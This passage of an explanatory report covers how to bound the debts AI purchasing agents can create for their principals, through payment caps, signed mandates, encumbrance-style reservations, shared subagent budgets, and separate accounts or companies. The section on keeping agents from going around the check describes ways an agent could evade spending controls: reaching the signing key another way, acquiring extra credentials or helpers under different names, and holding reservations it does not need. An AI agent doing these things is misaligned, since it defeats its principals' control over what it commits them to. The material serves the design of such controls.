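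Every purchase on the card is a small loan, which the limit covers, but the limit may not cover later charges that result from the purchase. Robinhood suggests that an agent could buy a dog toy for no more than $30, in which case the customer will probably owe only the price. It also suggests buying a website domain, which many sellers renew automatically each year, and booking a table at an exclusive restaurant. A booking can be free to make but carry a cancellation fee. If the fee is $50 a head, a table for eight is a contingent liability of $400, and the approval feature has no purchase to show the customer when the agent books it.

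A $1,000 monthly cap on the card permits $12,000 a year. It also permits $2,000 in two days, if the agent spends $1,000 on January 31 and another $1,000 on February 1. The table shows other things an agent could do under the cap.

| What the agent does | Card payments in the first month | What the principal could owe in total |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the full cap on one-off purchases every month for a year | $1,000 | $12,000 |
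| Signs a one-year contract at $1,000 a month | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Signs a three-year contract at $1,000 a month | $1,000 | $36,000 |
| Signs ten one-year contracts at $1,000 a month, with payments starting in the second month | $0 | $120,000 |

The first two rows have the same total but carry very different risks. A principal who stops the one-off purchases after a month has lost $1,000, while one who discovers the one-year contract after a month still owes $11,000. The cap won't block any of the remaining instalments, because each one fits within it. With the ten contracts, the card would pay one instalment in the second month and refuse nine, but the principal would still owe all ten.

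Lowering the cap has a limited effect because a contract can last several years. A cap of $83 a month keeps payments under $1,000 a year, but a three-year contract at that price still costs $2,988.

### x402: paying for each request

x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for individual web requests, usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The name comes from 402, the code a web server sends to mean "payment required". Coinbase contributed the standard to the x402 Foundation, which began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The current version, V2, dates from December 2025 (x402's *Writing* lists the releases).

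A purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as weather data.
2. The server replies with a quote, which names the price, the currency, the recipient and how long the offer lasts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
5. The server supplies the data, and a service called a facilitator sends the payment to the blockchain.

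In the example in x402's *Payment Schemes*, the weather data costs a tenth of a cent and the quote lasts 60 seconds.

The amount a signature commits the principal to pay depends on the payment scheme. Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* explains that under "exact", the sum is fixed when the agent signs. Under "upto", the agent signs for a maximum and the server charges for actual use, up to that amount. Batch settlement, a third scheme added in May 2026, collects many tiny payments and settles them together.

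A control on "upto" payments should count the maximum, because the agent can't know what the server will charge. If an agent signs ten requests for up to $200 each, it has authorised $2,000, even if each usually costs $20. If its wallet holds only $1,000, some of the payments could fail after the servers have done the work, and the sellers might then have a claim against the principal.

Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes adding credit to x402 explicitly, through a deferred scheme in which the agent signs now and pays later, in batches or through a subscription. Cloudflare was already testing a similar arrangement in which crawlers, programs that collect web pages, paid one combined charge at the end of each day. A crawler that collected 300,000 pages at one cent each would owe $3,000 before there was any payment for a control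 to check. x402's documentation doesn't currently list the deferred scheme.

### When a payment cap is enough

For some purchases, cash outflow and total exposure are the same, because nothing can fall due afterwards. A payment cap is then enough to limit both. This requires that:

- the agent pays in full before or when it receives the goods;
- the seller can't increase the charge afterwards;
- the purchase creates no further duties, such as a minimum term, a renewal or an indemnity.

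x402's "exact" scheme can meet all three conditions. An agent with $1,000 could buy a million of the weather reports and then stop. Its principal would have lost $1,000, perhaps foolishly, but would owe nothing. Circle sells agent wallets for this kind of buying, with spending controls and a catalogue of services that charge per request and need no subscription.

When payments are final, a principal may be unable to recover money from a dishonest seller. *SoK* lists the gap between payment and service among the unsolved problems of agent payments, since an agent can pay and receive nothing. Even then, the principal's loss can't exceed the payment.

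An approved-payee list is particularly useful because it can restrict the agent to sellers that offer only one-off, prepaid purchases, although it doesn't cap any amount by itself. Combined with a prepaid wallet and no access to credit, it limits the principal's debt without anyone having to read each contract. This arrangement would suit an agent that buys data or pictures, but not one that needs servers, staff or office space.

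### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in securely. AP2, currently at version 0.2, records a user's permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements that nobody can alter without detection.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and how much, and the companies that handle the payment check it. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase themselves. Otherwise, they sign an open mandate with conditions, and the agent later signs a closed one for a particular purchase. In one example, the user gives the agent permission for one hour to spend up to $200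 at one shop on a limited-edition sneaker, and the agent buys it for $199.

The first version of AP2 postponed standard methods for subscriptions. Version 0.2 partly adds them by letting a user set, in a *Payment Mandate*, how often the agent may pay, the maximum number of payments and a total budget. For example, a mandate might allow 12 monthly payments totaling up to $1,000. This is stricter than a monthly card cap because the budget never resets, although a second mandate would have its own budget.

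But the budget counts only payments, so a mandate can limit recurring payments without limiting recurring debt. If the agent uses a mandate with a $100 budget for the one-year data subscription, the budget runs out after two payments and the company still owes $500.

The checkout mandate doesn't close this gap. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the mandate's built-in conditions cover only which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. Neither condition can limit a contract to a month or forbid renewal. As a partial workaround, the user can approve only the monthly plan if the seller lists its monthly and annual plans as separate items.

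Developers can also add their own conditions to AP2, and one could limit the total a contract obliges the buyer to pay. The mandate would then provide a commitment-time check, made before the agent creates the debt. The seller would have to put that total in the signed checkout, and the merchant's software would have to support the new condition. A service that bills by use has no such total unless the seller promises a maximum.

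A smaller problem with AP2 is that its specification defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, presumably in dollars. Software that read the sneaker mandate's limit of 20,000 as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000 instead of the $200 the user intended.

### US limits on liability for unauthorised payments

US law may let the principal get back money from an unauthorised payment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that federal rules generally limit a customer's liability for unauthorised transactions to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. Card networks often promise zero liability. The issuer refunds the customer, then may recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the purchase.

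The debit limit depends on how quickly the customer tells the bank. A customer whose debit card is stolen is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they can be liable for all later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented. A principal who leaves an agent running and never reads the statements could lose this protection.

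The debit rules also cover only consumers' accounts. A company whose agent pays from a business bank account has to rely on its contract with the bank and on the card network's rules.

These limits apply only if the transaction was unauthorised, and the legal definitions do not clearly cover an agent's mistakes. Use of a credit card is unauthorised if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A debit transfer must also be made without actual authority, but transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or password do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person.

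Suppose a man tells his agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| What happens | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card number from the agent and uses it | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| The agent pays $900 for each ticket | Disputed | Probably authorised, because the man gave the agent access |
| The agent buys $400 tickets for the wrong night | Probably authorised | Probably authorised |
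| The seller never sends the tickets | He can dispute the charge under federal law | He depends mainly on the card network's rules |

Both definitions also refer to a person who uses the card, and software isn't a person. As with contracts, a court could treat the agent as the man's tool and the $900 purchases as his own. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have not yet applied the law of agency to autonomous AI.

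### Who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions

Banks have started to make customers responsible for what AI agents do with their accounts. In November 2026, Citi changed its online terms to treat anything an outside company's agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if hackers have taken over the agent. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) also reports related moves by JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens, as well as new terms at Wells Fargo that take effect on November 24.

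Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Its terms therefore mainly concern customers who give an agent their password anyway. Such an agent could do a lot of damage, because Citibank's terms for wire transfers treat any request made with the customer's login details as authorised, no matter who is signed in.

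Banks have a reasonable case against refunding customers whose agents overspend. A bank can see that an agent paid $900 but not that the customer set a limit of $400, and it had no part in choosing the agent. If banks had to refund every purchase a customer regretted, some customers would blame their agents for purchases they had wanted themselves. But banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents, which could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

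A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, as reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Unlike the bank or the customer, providers can at least fix the fault that caused the loss. The argument is much weaker when the instructions were vague, because an agent told to "get good seats" has not clearly exceeded them by paying $900.

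Citi's terms may not settle the matter even for its own customers. Federal law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights over unauthorised bank transfers, so if a hacker stole a customer's login details from an agent, the customer would have a strong argument for a refund. The bank's position is better when the agent made the mistake, because the customer gave the agent access. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers see potential for litigation.

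A signed AP2 mandate would make these disputes easier to decide. If the mandate set a maximum of $400 and a $900 payment went through, the customer could prove that the agent had exceeded its authority. The seller could use the mandate to prove that the agent had acted within its authority if it allowed $1,000 for any ticket at that venue.

Even a successful dispute recovers only a payment. If the company gets back the first $50 of its data subscription, the seller can still claim the other $550 under the contract. That claim depends on whether the agent had the power to bind the company, not on the card rules.

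## Counting commitments before they are made

A $1,000 monthly cap on card payments did not stop an agent from signing ten one-year contracts worth $120,000 in total, because no payment was due in the first month. A commitment-time control would block all ten, because it would charge each contract's full $12,000 price to the agent's budget before the agent could sign. Governments have long budgeted this way.

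### How governments budget for obligations

Government budgets track an obligation, the act that creates a liability, separately from the payment. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a client who hires a lawyer for a third of whatever a lawsuit recovers. The client takes on the liability by signing but pays later, if at all.

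Many public bodies do this through encumbrance accounting, which sets budget aside for goods they have ordered but not yet received. A $12,000 order for furniture goes through these steps:

1. Staff check that the agency has at least $12,000 of unused budget.
2. They approve the order and record a $12,000 encumbrance, which reduces the unused budget by that amount.
3. They send the order to the supplier.
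4. When the furniture arrives, they record the expenditure and cancel the encumbrance.

The budget check has to come before the supplier sees the order. Under the State of Ohio's *State Accounting Fiscal Essentials*, an encumbrance isn't valid until the request has passed every approval and budget check and become a purchase order.

An encumbrance is usually an order's expected cost, which may be less than its maximum cost. The California Department of General Services' *Encumbrances* requires staff to adjust an encumbrance that turns out to be materially too high or too low. If the furniture arrives with $900 of unexpected delivery charges, the agency may already have committed more than its budget.

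The Antideficiency Act makes it illegal for federal employees to "make or authorize an expenditure or obligation" that exceeds the money available in an appropriation, the sum Congress has approved for a purpose (U.S. Code, *Limitations on expending and obligating amounts*). Congress wanted to stop agencies from using up a year's money in the first few months, according to the White House's budget office (OMB, 2025). Employees who break the law face discipline, and those who do so knowingly and willfully can face criminal penalties.

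The Act also covers contingent liabilities. According to the Justice Department's legal opinion *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012), an obligation includes a duty that could become a debt because of the other party's actions. An authorised employee who accepts an uncapped indemnity therefore breaks the law immediately, even if nobody ever makes a claim.

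An Army case from 1975 shows why a limit on payments would not be enough. On November 11, the Secretary of the Army halted all payments from several overcommitted accounts, which kept the cash in the accounts but did not reduce what the Army owed. According to GAO, about 900 contractors were still working or waiting for payment on 1,200 contracts.

The Act is also why many federal offices close when Congress hasn't approved their funding. This happened for 42 days from October 1, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. An employee who comes to work adds to the wages the government owes, much as a running server adds to a cloud bill.

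### Purchasing systems in companies

Businesses can apply the same control with ordinary accounting software. Oracle's *Work with Commitments and Encumbrances* describes a system that can record a commitment each time someone enters a line on a purchase order. The calculation is simple, and Packt's *Transaction entry*, part of a software guide, sets it out:

**Available budget = budget − actual spending − encumbrances**

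With a budget of $20,000, an order for $12,000 leaves $8,000 available, and the software will not automatically approve another order for more than that. When the goods arrive, the $12,000 moves from encumbrances to actual spending, so the available budget stays at $8,000.

A company can weaken the limit by setting a tolerance, a margin by which orders may exceed the budget. A 10% tolerance would raise the $20,000 limit to $22,000. The software also counts only the orders that people enter, so it leaves out the debt a manager creates by signing a lease without raising a purchase order.

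### How often these limits fail

US agencies must report violations of the Antideficiency Act. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine reports, three of which involved spending or committing more than the available funds. Nine is a small number for a government of that size, but agencies can report only the violations they find, and one of the nine reports concerned a violation from 2017.

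The dollar amounts don't reliably show how badly the control failed. The largest, $4.884 billion, came from an Export-Import Bank loan for a gas project in Mozambique. The bank had a large enough appropriation, but it approved the loan before OMB had released enough of the money for that year.

Two smaller cases are more useful for anyone designing a control for agents:

- Army National Guard units promised $102 million too much in bonuses over 2021 and 2022, after the system that monitored these promises went offline. The excess was less than 1% of the budget in each year. A control that refused new commitments whenever its records were unavailable would have prevented it.
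- The Board of Veterans' Appeals overcommitted $372,876 because a payments office processed three awards of back pay before anyone checked the available funds. The Board now sets aside $1 million at the end of each year for awards that may come later.

Controls can be much weaker elsewhere. Daily Excelsior's *IMF slams Pak's weak financial management, recommends minimising misuse of taxpayer money* reports that Pakistan's National Assembly approved 9.4 trillion rupees of spending overruns in 2024–25, five times the previous year's figure. The International Monetary Fund found that officials carried out several stages of spending by hand, outside the accounting system. PEFA, an international programme that grades governments' financial management, gives its top grade only if comprehensive controls limit commitments to both the approved budget and the cash a government expects to have (*Internal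 controls on nonsalary expenditure*).

Companies generally don't publish their own purchasing overruns, so it is hard to say whether they do better. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed budget overruns by AI agents from 2023 to 2026, across 21 software frameworks for building agents. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem keeps recurring but not how common it is.

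### The reservation algorithm

A control for an agent can use the same method with a stricter figure. Instead of the expected cost of an action, it reserves an upper bound U, the most the action could ever cost the principal. U includes fees, future instalments and contingent liabilities. If B is the budget, S is the money spent so far and R is the total of all current reservations, the control works like this:

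1. The agent proposes an action but can't yet carry it out.
2. The control works out U.
3. If S + R + U ≤ B, the control adds U to R and lets the agent go ahead. Otherwise it refuses.
4. As each payment goes out, the control moves that amount from R to S.
5. When nothing more can fall due, the control releases whatever is left of the reservation.

For the one-year data subscription, U is $600. After the first $50 payment, S is $50 and R is $550. The subscription still takes up $600 of the budget, so the agent can't spend the $550 on something else.

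B is a fixed number, not an account balance. If the agent receives $200 for selling an option or borrows $5,000, the balance rises but B doesn't.

The algorithm keeps the principal's total exposure within B if three conditions hold:

- Every action that could create a debt goes through the check.
- Every U is a true upper bound.
- The check and the reservation happen as a single step, so nothing can change between them.

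The proof is by induction, which means showing that the limit holds at the start and that no event can break it. At the start, S and R are zero and the principal owes nothing. Now suppose that, at some later point, total exposure is no more than S + R, and S + R is no more than B. One of four things can happen next:

- **The control refuses an action.** Nothing changes.
- **The control approves an action.** Exposure rises by at most U, and R rises by exactly U, so exposure is still no more than S + R. The check has already established that the new S + R is no more than B.
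- **A payment goes out.** The same amount leaves R and enters S, so their sum doesn't change.
- **An action settles.** If it cost C in total, the control releases U − C. Nothing more can fall due on that action, so the remaining total still covers everything the principal could owe.

The limit therefore holds after any number of events. The proof assumes nothing about what the agent wants or how clever it is, except that it can't get around the check. But the result depends on all three conditions, and each can be difficult to meet in practice.

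### Two requests for $60

Suppose an agent with a $100 budget sends two requests at almost the same time, each for a $60 purchase. The table compares the results when the control checks the budget and records the reservation in separate steps with the results when it does both in a single step.

| Order of events | Separate steps | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Request A arrives | $0 reserved, so $60 fits | The control checks and reserves $60 |
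| Request B arrives | Still $0 reserved, so $60 fits | $60 + $60 is more than $100, so the control refuses |
| The control records A | $60 reserved | – |
| The control records B | $120 reserved | – |
| Most the principal could owe | $120 | $60 |

With separate steps, both checks are correct when they run, but the principal can still end up owing $20 more than the budget. With 50 simultaneous requests, the total owed could reach $3,000.

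The usual solution is a lock, which makes each request wait until the control has finished with the one before. Khan tested this with several subagents (helpers that a main agent starts) drawing on one budget. The version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Three corrected versions, including one with an ordinary lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that won't compile if a programmer accidentally lets two subagents use the same money, but the lock alone was enough to protect the budget.

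### Five proposals for a $1,000 agent

In the next table, an agent with a $1,000 budget proposes five kinds of action, some of them twice on different terms. Each option contract covers 100 shares.

| Proposed action | Budget still free | Upper bound U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a call option for $200 | $1,000 | $200 | Approve |
| Sell an uncovered call | $800 | None | Refuse |
| Start a $5-an-hour server with no cap | $800 | None | Ask for a cap or prepayment |
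| Start the same server with a $200 hard cap | $800 | $320 | Approve |
| Buy a three-year cloud plan at $10 an hour | $480 | $262,800 | Refuse |
| Order $400 of sensors with an uncapped indemnity | $480 | None | Send to a person |
| Order the sensors on terms that cap everything owed at $450 | $480 | $450 | Approve |

Even the bought option, which looks like the easiest case, can lead to a loss of more than $200. US brokers normally exercise an option automatically if it is worth exercising when it expires. With a $50 strike, that would commit the principal to buying $5,000 of shares, which could then fall in value. The loss stays at $200 only if the control treats the exercise as a new action or ensures that the agent sells the option before it expires.

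No reservation is large enough for the uncovered call, because its possible loss has no limit. Buying a call with a $60 strike to offset the one sold with a $50 strike would cap the loss at $850 on the prices used earlier. The control would still reject the pair, because the agent has only $800 left.

The server needs limits on both its hourly rate and its running time. Its $320 bound is based on a quota that holds the rate at $5 an hour and billing data that can be a day old, so charges could exceed the $200 cap by up to $120. The cap must also stop the server permanently, not just until the next month. Prepaid credit of $200 without automatic top-ups would allow a smaller reservation if the provider stops the server when the credit runs out.

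The three-year plan has a clear maximum cost, but it is far too high. With $480 left, the most the agent could afford over three years is less than two cents an hour.

If the uncapped sensor contract goes to a person who accepts the same terms, the company's exposure becomes unlimited, whatever figure the control records. The person can help by getting the supplier to agree to a maximum, as in the last row, or by deciding that the company will knowingly take a risk the agent's budget doesn't cover.

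After these decisions, the agent has spent $200 and reserved $770, which leaves $30. If it permanently shuts down the server after 20 hours, the bill is $100 and the control releases the other $220 reserved for it. When the company pays $400 for the sensors, however, the remaining $50 has to stay reserved until the supplier can no longer make a claim, which could take years.

### Contracts written in ordinary language

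The control can calculate U for an option from a few numbers. For a contract, it has to find the price, term length, renewal rules, fees and any liability limits, which may be spread over 30 pages.

An AI model could read the contract and estimate U, but the proof fails if the estimate is wrong. If the model overlooks an open-ended promise in 1% of contracts, an agent that accepts 200 contracts will accept about two such promises. A dishonest seller could also write the contract in wording that the model tends to misread. It is safer to treat U as unlimited unless the contract matches a template that a person has approved, or the seller has agreed to a maximum total in a separate field.

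A free service can expose its user to unlimited liability. In one of the cases behind the Justice Department's 2012 opinion, a government employee registered with websites to download free photographs. One site's terms required users to cover, without limit, its losses and legal fees arising from their use of the site. A control based only on price would have set U at zero.

The Justice Department notes that courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking, whether or not the user reads them. Courts sometimes enforce terms against people who merely use a website, if the site gave them reasonable notice. An agent that visits hundreds of websites might therefore accept hundreds of contracts without clicking anything. A control that refused every action without a finite U would probably keep the agent off much of the internet.

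The US government deals with this through a contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013). The clause makes any indemnity in a seller's online terms unenforceable if it would break the Antideficiency Act, even if an employee clicks "I agree". It applies automatically to very small purchases, including those made with a government payment card, so an official can buy $50 of software without searching its terms for an unlimited indemnity.

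Private companies don't get this protection automatically, but they could negotiate a similar clause with the suppliers they use most and let the agent buy freely only from those suppliers. The clause should state a maximum amount, as federal indemnities must. The Justice Department's *Indemnification Agreements and the Anti-Deficiency Act* requires both a limit on liability and a statement that the government will pay no more than the funds available at the time.

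### Positions that offset each other

Adding up a separate U for each action can greatly overstate the risk when one position protects against losses on another. A control applied to each trade separately would block the agent from selling the $50 call even if it already owned the protective $60 call.

To deal with this, the control can calculate the worst loss on the whole set of positions before and after a proposed trade:

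**U = worst loss after the trade − worst loss before it**

If the agent first buys the $60 call for $50, its worst loss is $50. Selling the $50 call for $200 then raises the worst loss to $850, so U for the sale is $800. If the agent tries to sell before it buys, the control has to reject the sale, because the call would be uncovered until the purchase went through.

This method also means that even some trades that bring in cash need a check. Selling the protective call, for example, would make the possible loss unlimited again, so the control must block the sale until the agent has closed the other half of the trade.

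An offset should reduce U only if it will last as long as the risk does. Automatic deleveraging can close a protective short position in a crash, and a stop-loss order can sell below its chosen price, so neither the short position nor the stop-loss order is reliable enough to lower an upper bound.

### Subagents that share a budget

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a team of four research agents that ran up a $47,000 bill because two of them spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. They propose a rule that the budgets an agent gives its subagents can't add up to more than its own. The rule applies at every level, so a subagent can pass on only part of what it received.

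Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents, and the agents' combined token use never exceeded the overall budget. In one task, however, an agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The rule for dividing a budget was sound, but a single large request could still push an agent over its limit because the software counted a request's tokens only after the request had finished.

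They also report that budgets cut token use by 90% in a coding test. That figure may exaggerate the effect of budgets, because the agents with budgets were allowed at most three attempts per problem and the others were allowed six. The agents with budgets solved 53% of the problems and the others solved 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dividing the money in advance is safe but inflexible. If an agent splits $1,000 equally among four subagents, none of them can make a $300 purchase, even if the other three have nothing to buy. A shared budget would allow the purchase, but each subagent would have to check the same records before every commitment.

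In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove that when subagents sharing a budget lose contact with each other, no design can both let each one spend all the remaining money without waiting and prevent overspending. For example, if $60 remains and each of two subagents tries to spend it all, they can spend $120 between them. To prevent this, the system has to assign the $60 to one of them beforehand or make at least one of them wait.

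A lost message can cause overspending even when the division was correct. Suppose two subagents have $50 each:

1. The first subagent spends its $50.
2. The second sends a $50 payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The control assumes after a while that the payment failed, and gives the $50 to the first subagent.
4. The first subagent spends it.
5. The second subagent's payment goes through after all, which brings the total to $150.

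Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a missing reply looks the same whether the payment failed or is just slow. Zhu and Wang would keep the $50 reserved until the system that receives the request confirms either the final charge or that the payment didn't go through and no longer can. If neither confirmation comes, the money stays reserved.

Zhu and Wang prove that this keeps total exposure within the budget, on assumptions that include the three conditions above. The proof also requires that the receiving system never charge more than the reserved maximum, and they state that their guarantee isn't available where nobody can enforce that maximum. They tested the method on two connected programs with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, and the limit held every time, but they have not tested it in a live business.

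### Money tied up in reservations

The main cost of reserving for the worst case is that the agent can do less. On average, the amount tied up is:

**Reserved budget = purchases per day × average reservation × days until release**

An agent that makes ten purchases a day, reserves $20 for each and waits five days for each to settle will have about $1,000 reserved at any time. If most purchases end up costing $5, a $1,000 budget supports only about $50 of actual spending a day. Confirming the final price within one day would free four fifths of the reserved money without weakening the limit.

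Better estimates also reduce how much a service has to reserve. Khan's simplest method reserved four to six times what requests to AI models actually cost, so a service that spent $500 a day would have to reserve up to $3,000. A method that learned from earlier requests cut the typical reservation to about twice the cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each request.

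A serious weakness of all three methods is that they can underestimate the cost of models that reason in hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for that text, but the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover it. Khan warns that his reservations are not true upper bounds for these models, and recommends relying mainly on the providers' own limits on reasoning.

A reservation is an entry in a budget, so the company can keep the reserved $1,000 in a savings account and earn interest on it, as long as it can withdraw the money before a bill falls due.

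People or agents may also reserve money they don't need, to stop others from using it. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *State Administrative and Accounting Manual* (2026) bans "dummy" encumbrances that agencies create to avoid giving up unspent funds. A subagent that expected its budget to shrink might do something similar. A control can prevent this by requiring a specific purchase for each reservation and an expiry date for proposals the agent hasn't yet acted on. Once the agent has acted, the reservation must not expire until the debt can no longer arise.

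### How banks count undrawn credit

Banks face a similar problem when they promise to lend. A company with an unused $1 million credit line could borrow all of it tomorrow, but most customers don't use their whole limit. Under the international Basel III standards, banks generally count 40% of an unused commitment, or $400,000 in this case, when they calculate how much capital they need. They count only 10%, or $100,000, if they can cancel the commitment at any time without notice.

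These percentages reflect how much customers are likely to borrow, but a customer can still draw the whole line and owe the bank $1 million. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, many companies drew on their credit lines at the same time.

Under the 40% weighting, an agent with a $1,000 budget could make commitments worth up to $2,500, and at 10%, up to $10,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's charge of 52 cents per dollar is a more careful version of the same idea, but it also leaves some chance of a larger loss.

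Weighting suits a bank much better than it suits most principals. A bank has thousands of customers who usually need money at different times, and it holds capital in case its estimate is wrong. An agent may make all its commitments because of the same mistake, such as misreading how many sensors a project needs, and they will then all go wrong together. If every commitment is weighted at 40%, a weighted budget of $1,000 is the same as a worst-case budget of $2,500. A principal who can afford to lose $2,500 might as well set that limit openly.

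### Keeping the agent from going around the check

Whether every action goes through the check depends mostly on who holds the passwords and keys. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent never holds the key that signs its cryptocurrency payments and agreements. Separate software applies eight checks before it signs, including a limit on each transaction, a list of approved recipients and an overall budget. The software reads the amount from the document it is about to sign, so an agent can't get a $20,000 order approved by describing it as $200.

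Wang acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds if the agent can reach the signing key another way. The system comes with 208 software tests, but Wang had not yet measured how well it stops bad transactions. Wang's goal is for it to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or referring to a person at most 5% of legitimate ones. Even if the system meets that goal, one missed transaction could exceed the whole budget. The checks also can't stop an agent from accepting a contract on a website that doesn't require a signature with that key.

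An agent can also gain new ways to create debts without spending anything. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give three examples:

- An agent pays an approved $20 for a server that should only read data, but the server comes with an administrator's password.
- An agent allowed one active helper signs up for four free ones under different names.
- An agent gets a refund for a service but keeps a password that still works.

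A budget check would approve all of these, since the first costs no more than the agreed price, the free helpers cost nothing and the refund returns money. Zhu and Wang's system therefore holds anything the agent acquires until the system has checked what it can do. They prove eight safety properties, again assuming that the agent can't bypass the system. In tests, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose these sequences themselves, so the results show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules cover everything an agent might try.

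The same approach would close a gap in the reservation algorithm. If an agent opens a free cloud account that bills after use, U for opening the account appears to be zero, but the agent could then start servers there without the control detecting them. The control should store the new account's password and let the agent use the account only through the check.

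## Separate accounts, companies and insurance

A reservation control stops an agent from making commitments its principal can't afford. A principal can instead let the agent sign any contract and limit what creditors can collect afterwards. This limit doesn't require anyone to read every contract, so it can still work when the agent misreads one. But the agent can still create the debt, and someone else bears whatever the principal doesn't pay.

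### A separately funded account

The simplest arrangement is to put $1,000 in a separate account and give the agent access to nothing else. This limits the principal's loss to $1,000 only if the law or the customer agreement stops the broker from claiming more. European negative balance protection does this for some products. Without such protection, the principal owes any deficit personally, because an account isn't a separate legal person.

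Suppose the principal also has $9,000 of savings, and the agent's trades use up the $1,000 and leave a deficit of $4,000.

| Terms and location of the savings | What the broker can do | Principal's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The broker can claim only the money in the agent's account | Nothing more | $1,000 |
| The savings are at the same broker, which can claim from other accounts | Take $4,000 from the savings | $5,000 |
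| The savings are at another firm, but the principal owes the deficit | Demand payment, then sue | $5,000, plus any interest and legal costs |

Coinbase's futures terms are similar to the arrangement in the table's second row. A customer agreement may use the term "lien" or "right of set-off" for a firm's power to collect a debt from the customer's other accounts there. Keeping savings at another firm makes the debt harder to collect but doesn't cancel it.

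### Contracts that limit recourse

A creditor can agree in advance to limit what it can recover, either to the collateral alone (a non-recourse loan) or to an agreed maximum.

These terms work if they cover every claim the creditor might make, unless the contract or the law makes an exception. Many non-recourse loans make the borrower personally liable for fraud, which could matter if an agent invents facts in a loan application. Some countries also don't let a contract exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

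Companies that sell AI agents already protect themselves this way. According to Clifford Chance, they typically disclaim responsibility for what the software does, exclude lost profits and cap their total liability at the fees the customer has paid. Suppose a customer pays $200 a month for an agent that wrongly orders $20,000 of sensors. If the seller's liability is capped at one year's fees, the customer could recover at most $2,400, and the disclaimer might reduce that to nothing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that companies will try harder to limit their liability as people come to treat software as acting independently.

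A cap binds only people who have agreed to it. If the agent harms someone who has never dealt with its principal, that person can claim the full amount.

### A company that holds the agent's money

A limited company can protect its owner from claims by strangers too. The company is a legal person, so it can own the agent's money and sign contracts in its own name. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a company's debts are "solely" its own, whether they come from a contract or an accident, and an owner isn't liable for them just because they own or manage the company.

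Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into a new company, and its agent runs up $60,000 of debt on things that turn out to be worthless. The creditors share the $10,000, about 17 cents for each dollar they are owed, and lose the other $50,000. The company limits the owner's loss to $10,000, but the total loss is still $60,000.

The next table assumes that the company owes half of the $60,000 to one supplier.

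| What happens | Owner loses | Creditors lose |
|---|---|---|
| The company's protection holds | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| The owner had guaranteed the supplier's $30,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| A court makes the owner pay all the company's debts | $60,000 | $0, if the owner has the money |

In the second row, the company pays the supplier $5,000 and the owner has to pay the other $25,000. Delaware law expressly allows owners to accept this liability. Credit applications for small companies often include a personal guarantee, so an agent with authority to sign for both the owner and the company could remove the owner's protection by itself.

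Courts occasionally disregard a company and hold its owner liable for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The usual grounds, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), are that the owner gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with personal ones or used it to hide fraud. An owner who pays household bills from the agent's company account therefore risks personal liability. Failing to observe company formalities matters less in some places. Under the D.C. Code's *Liability of members and managers*, for example, it is not a ground for holding the owners liable.

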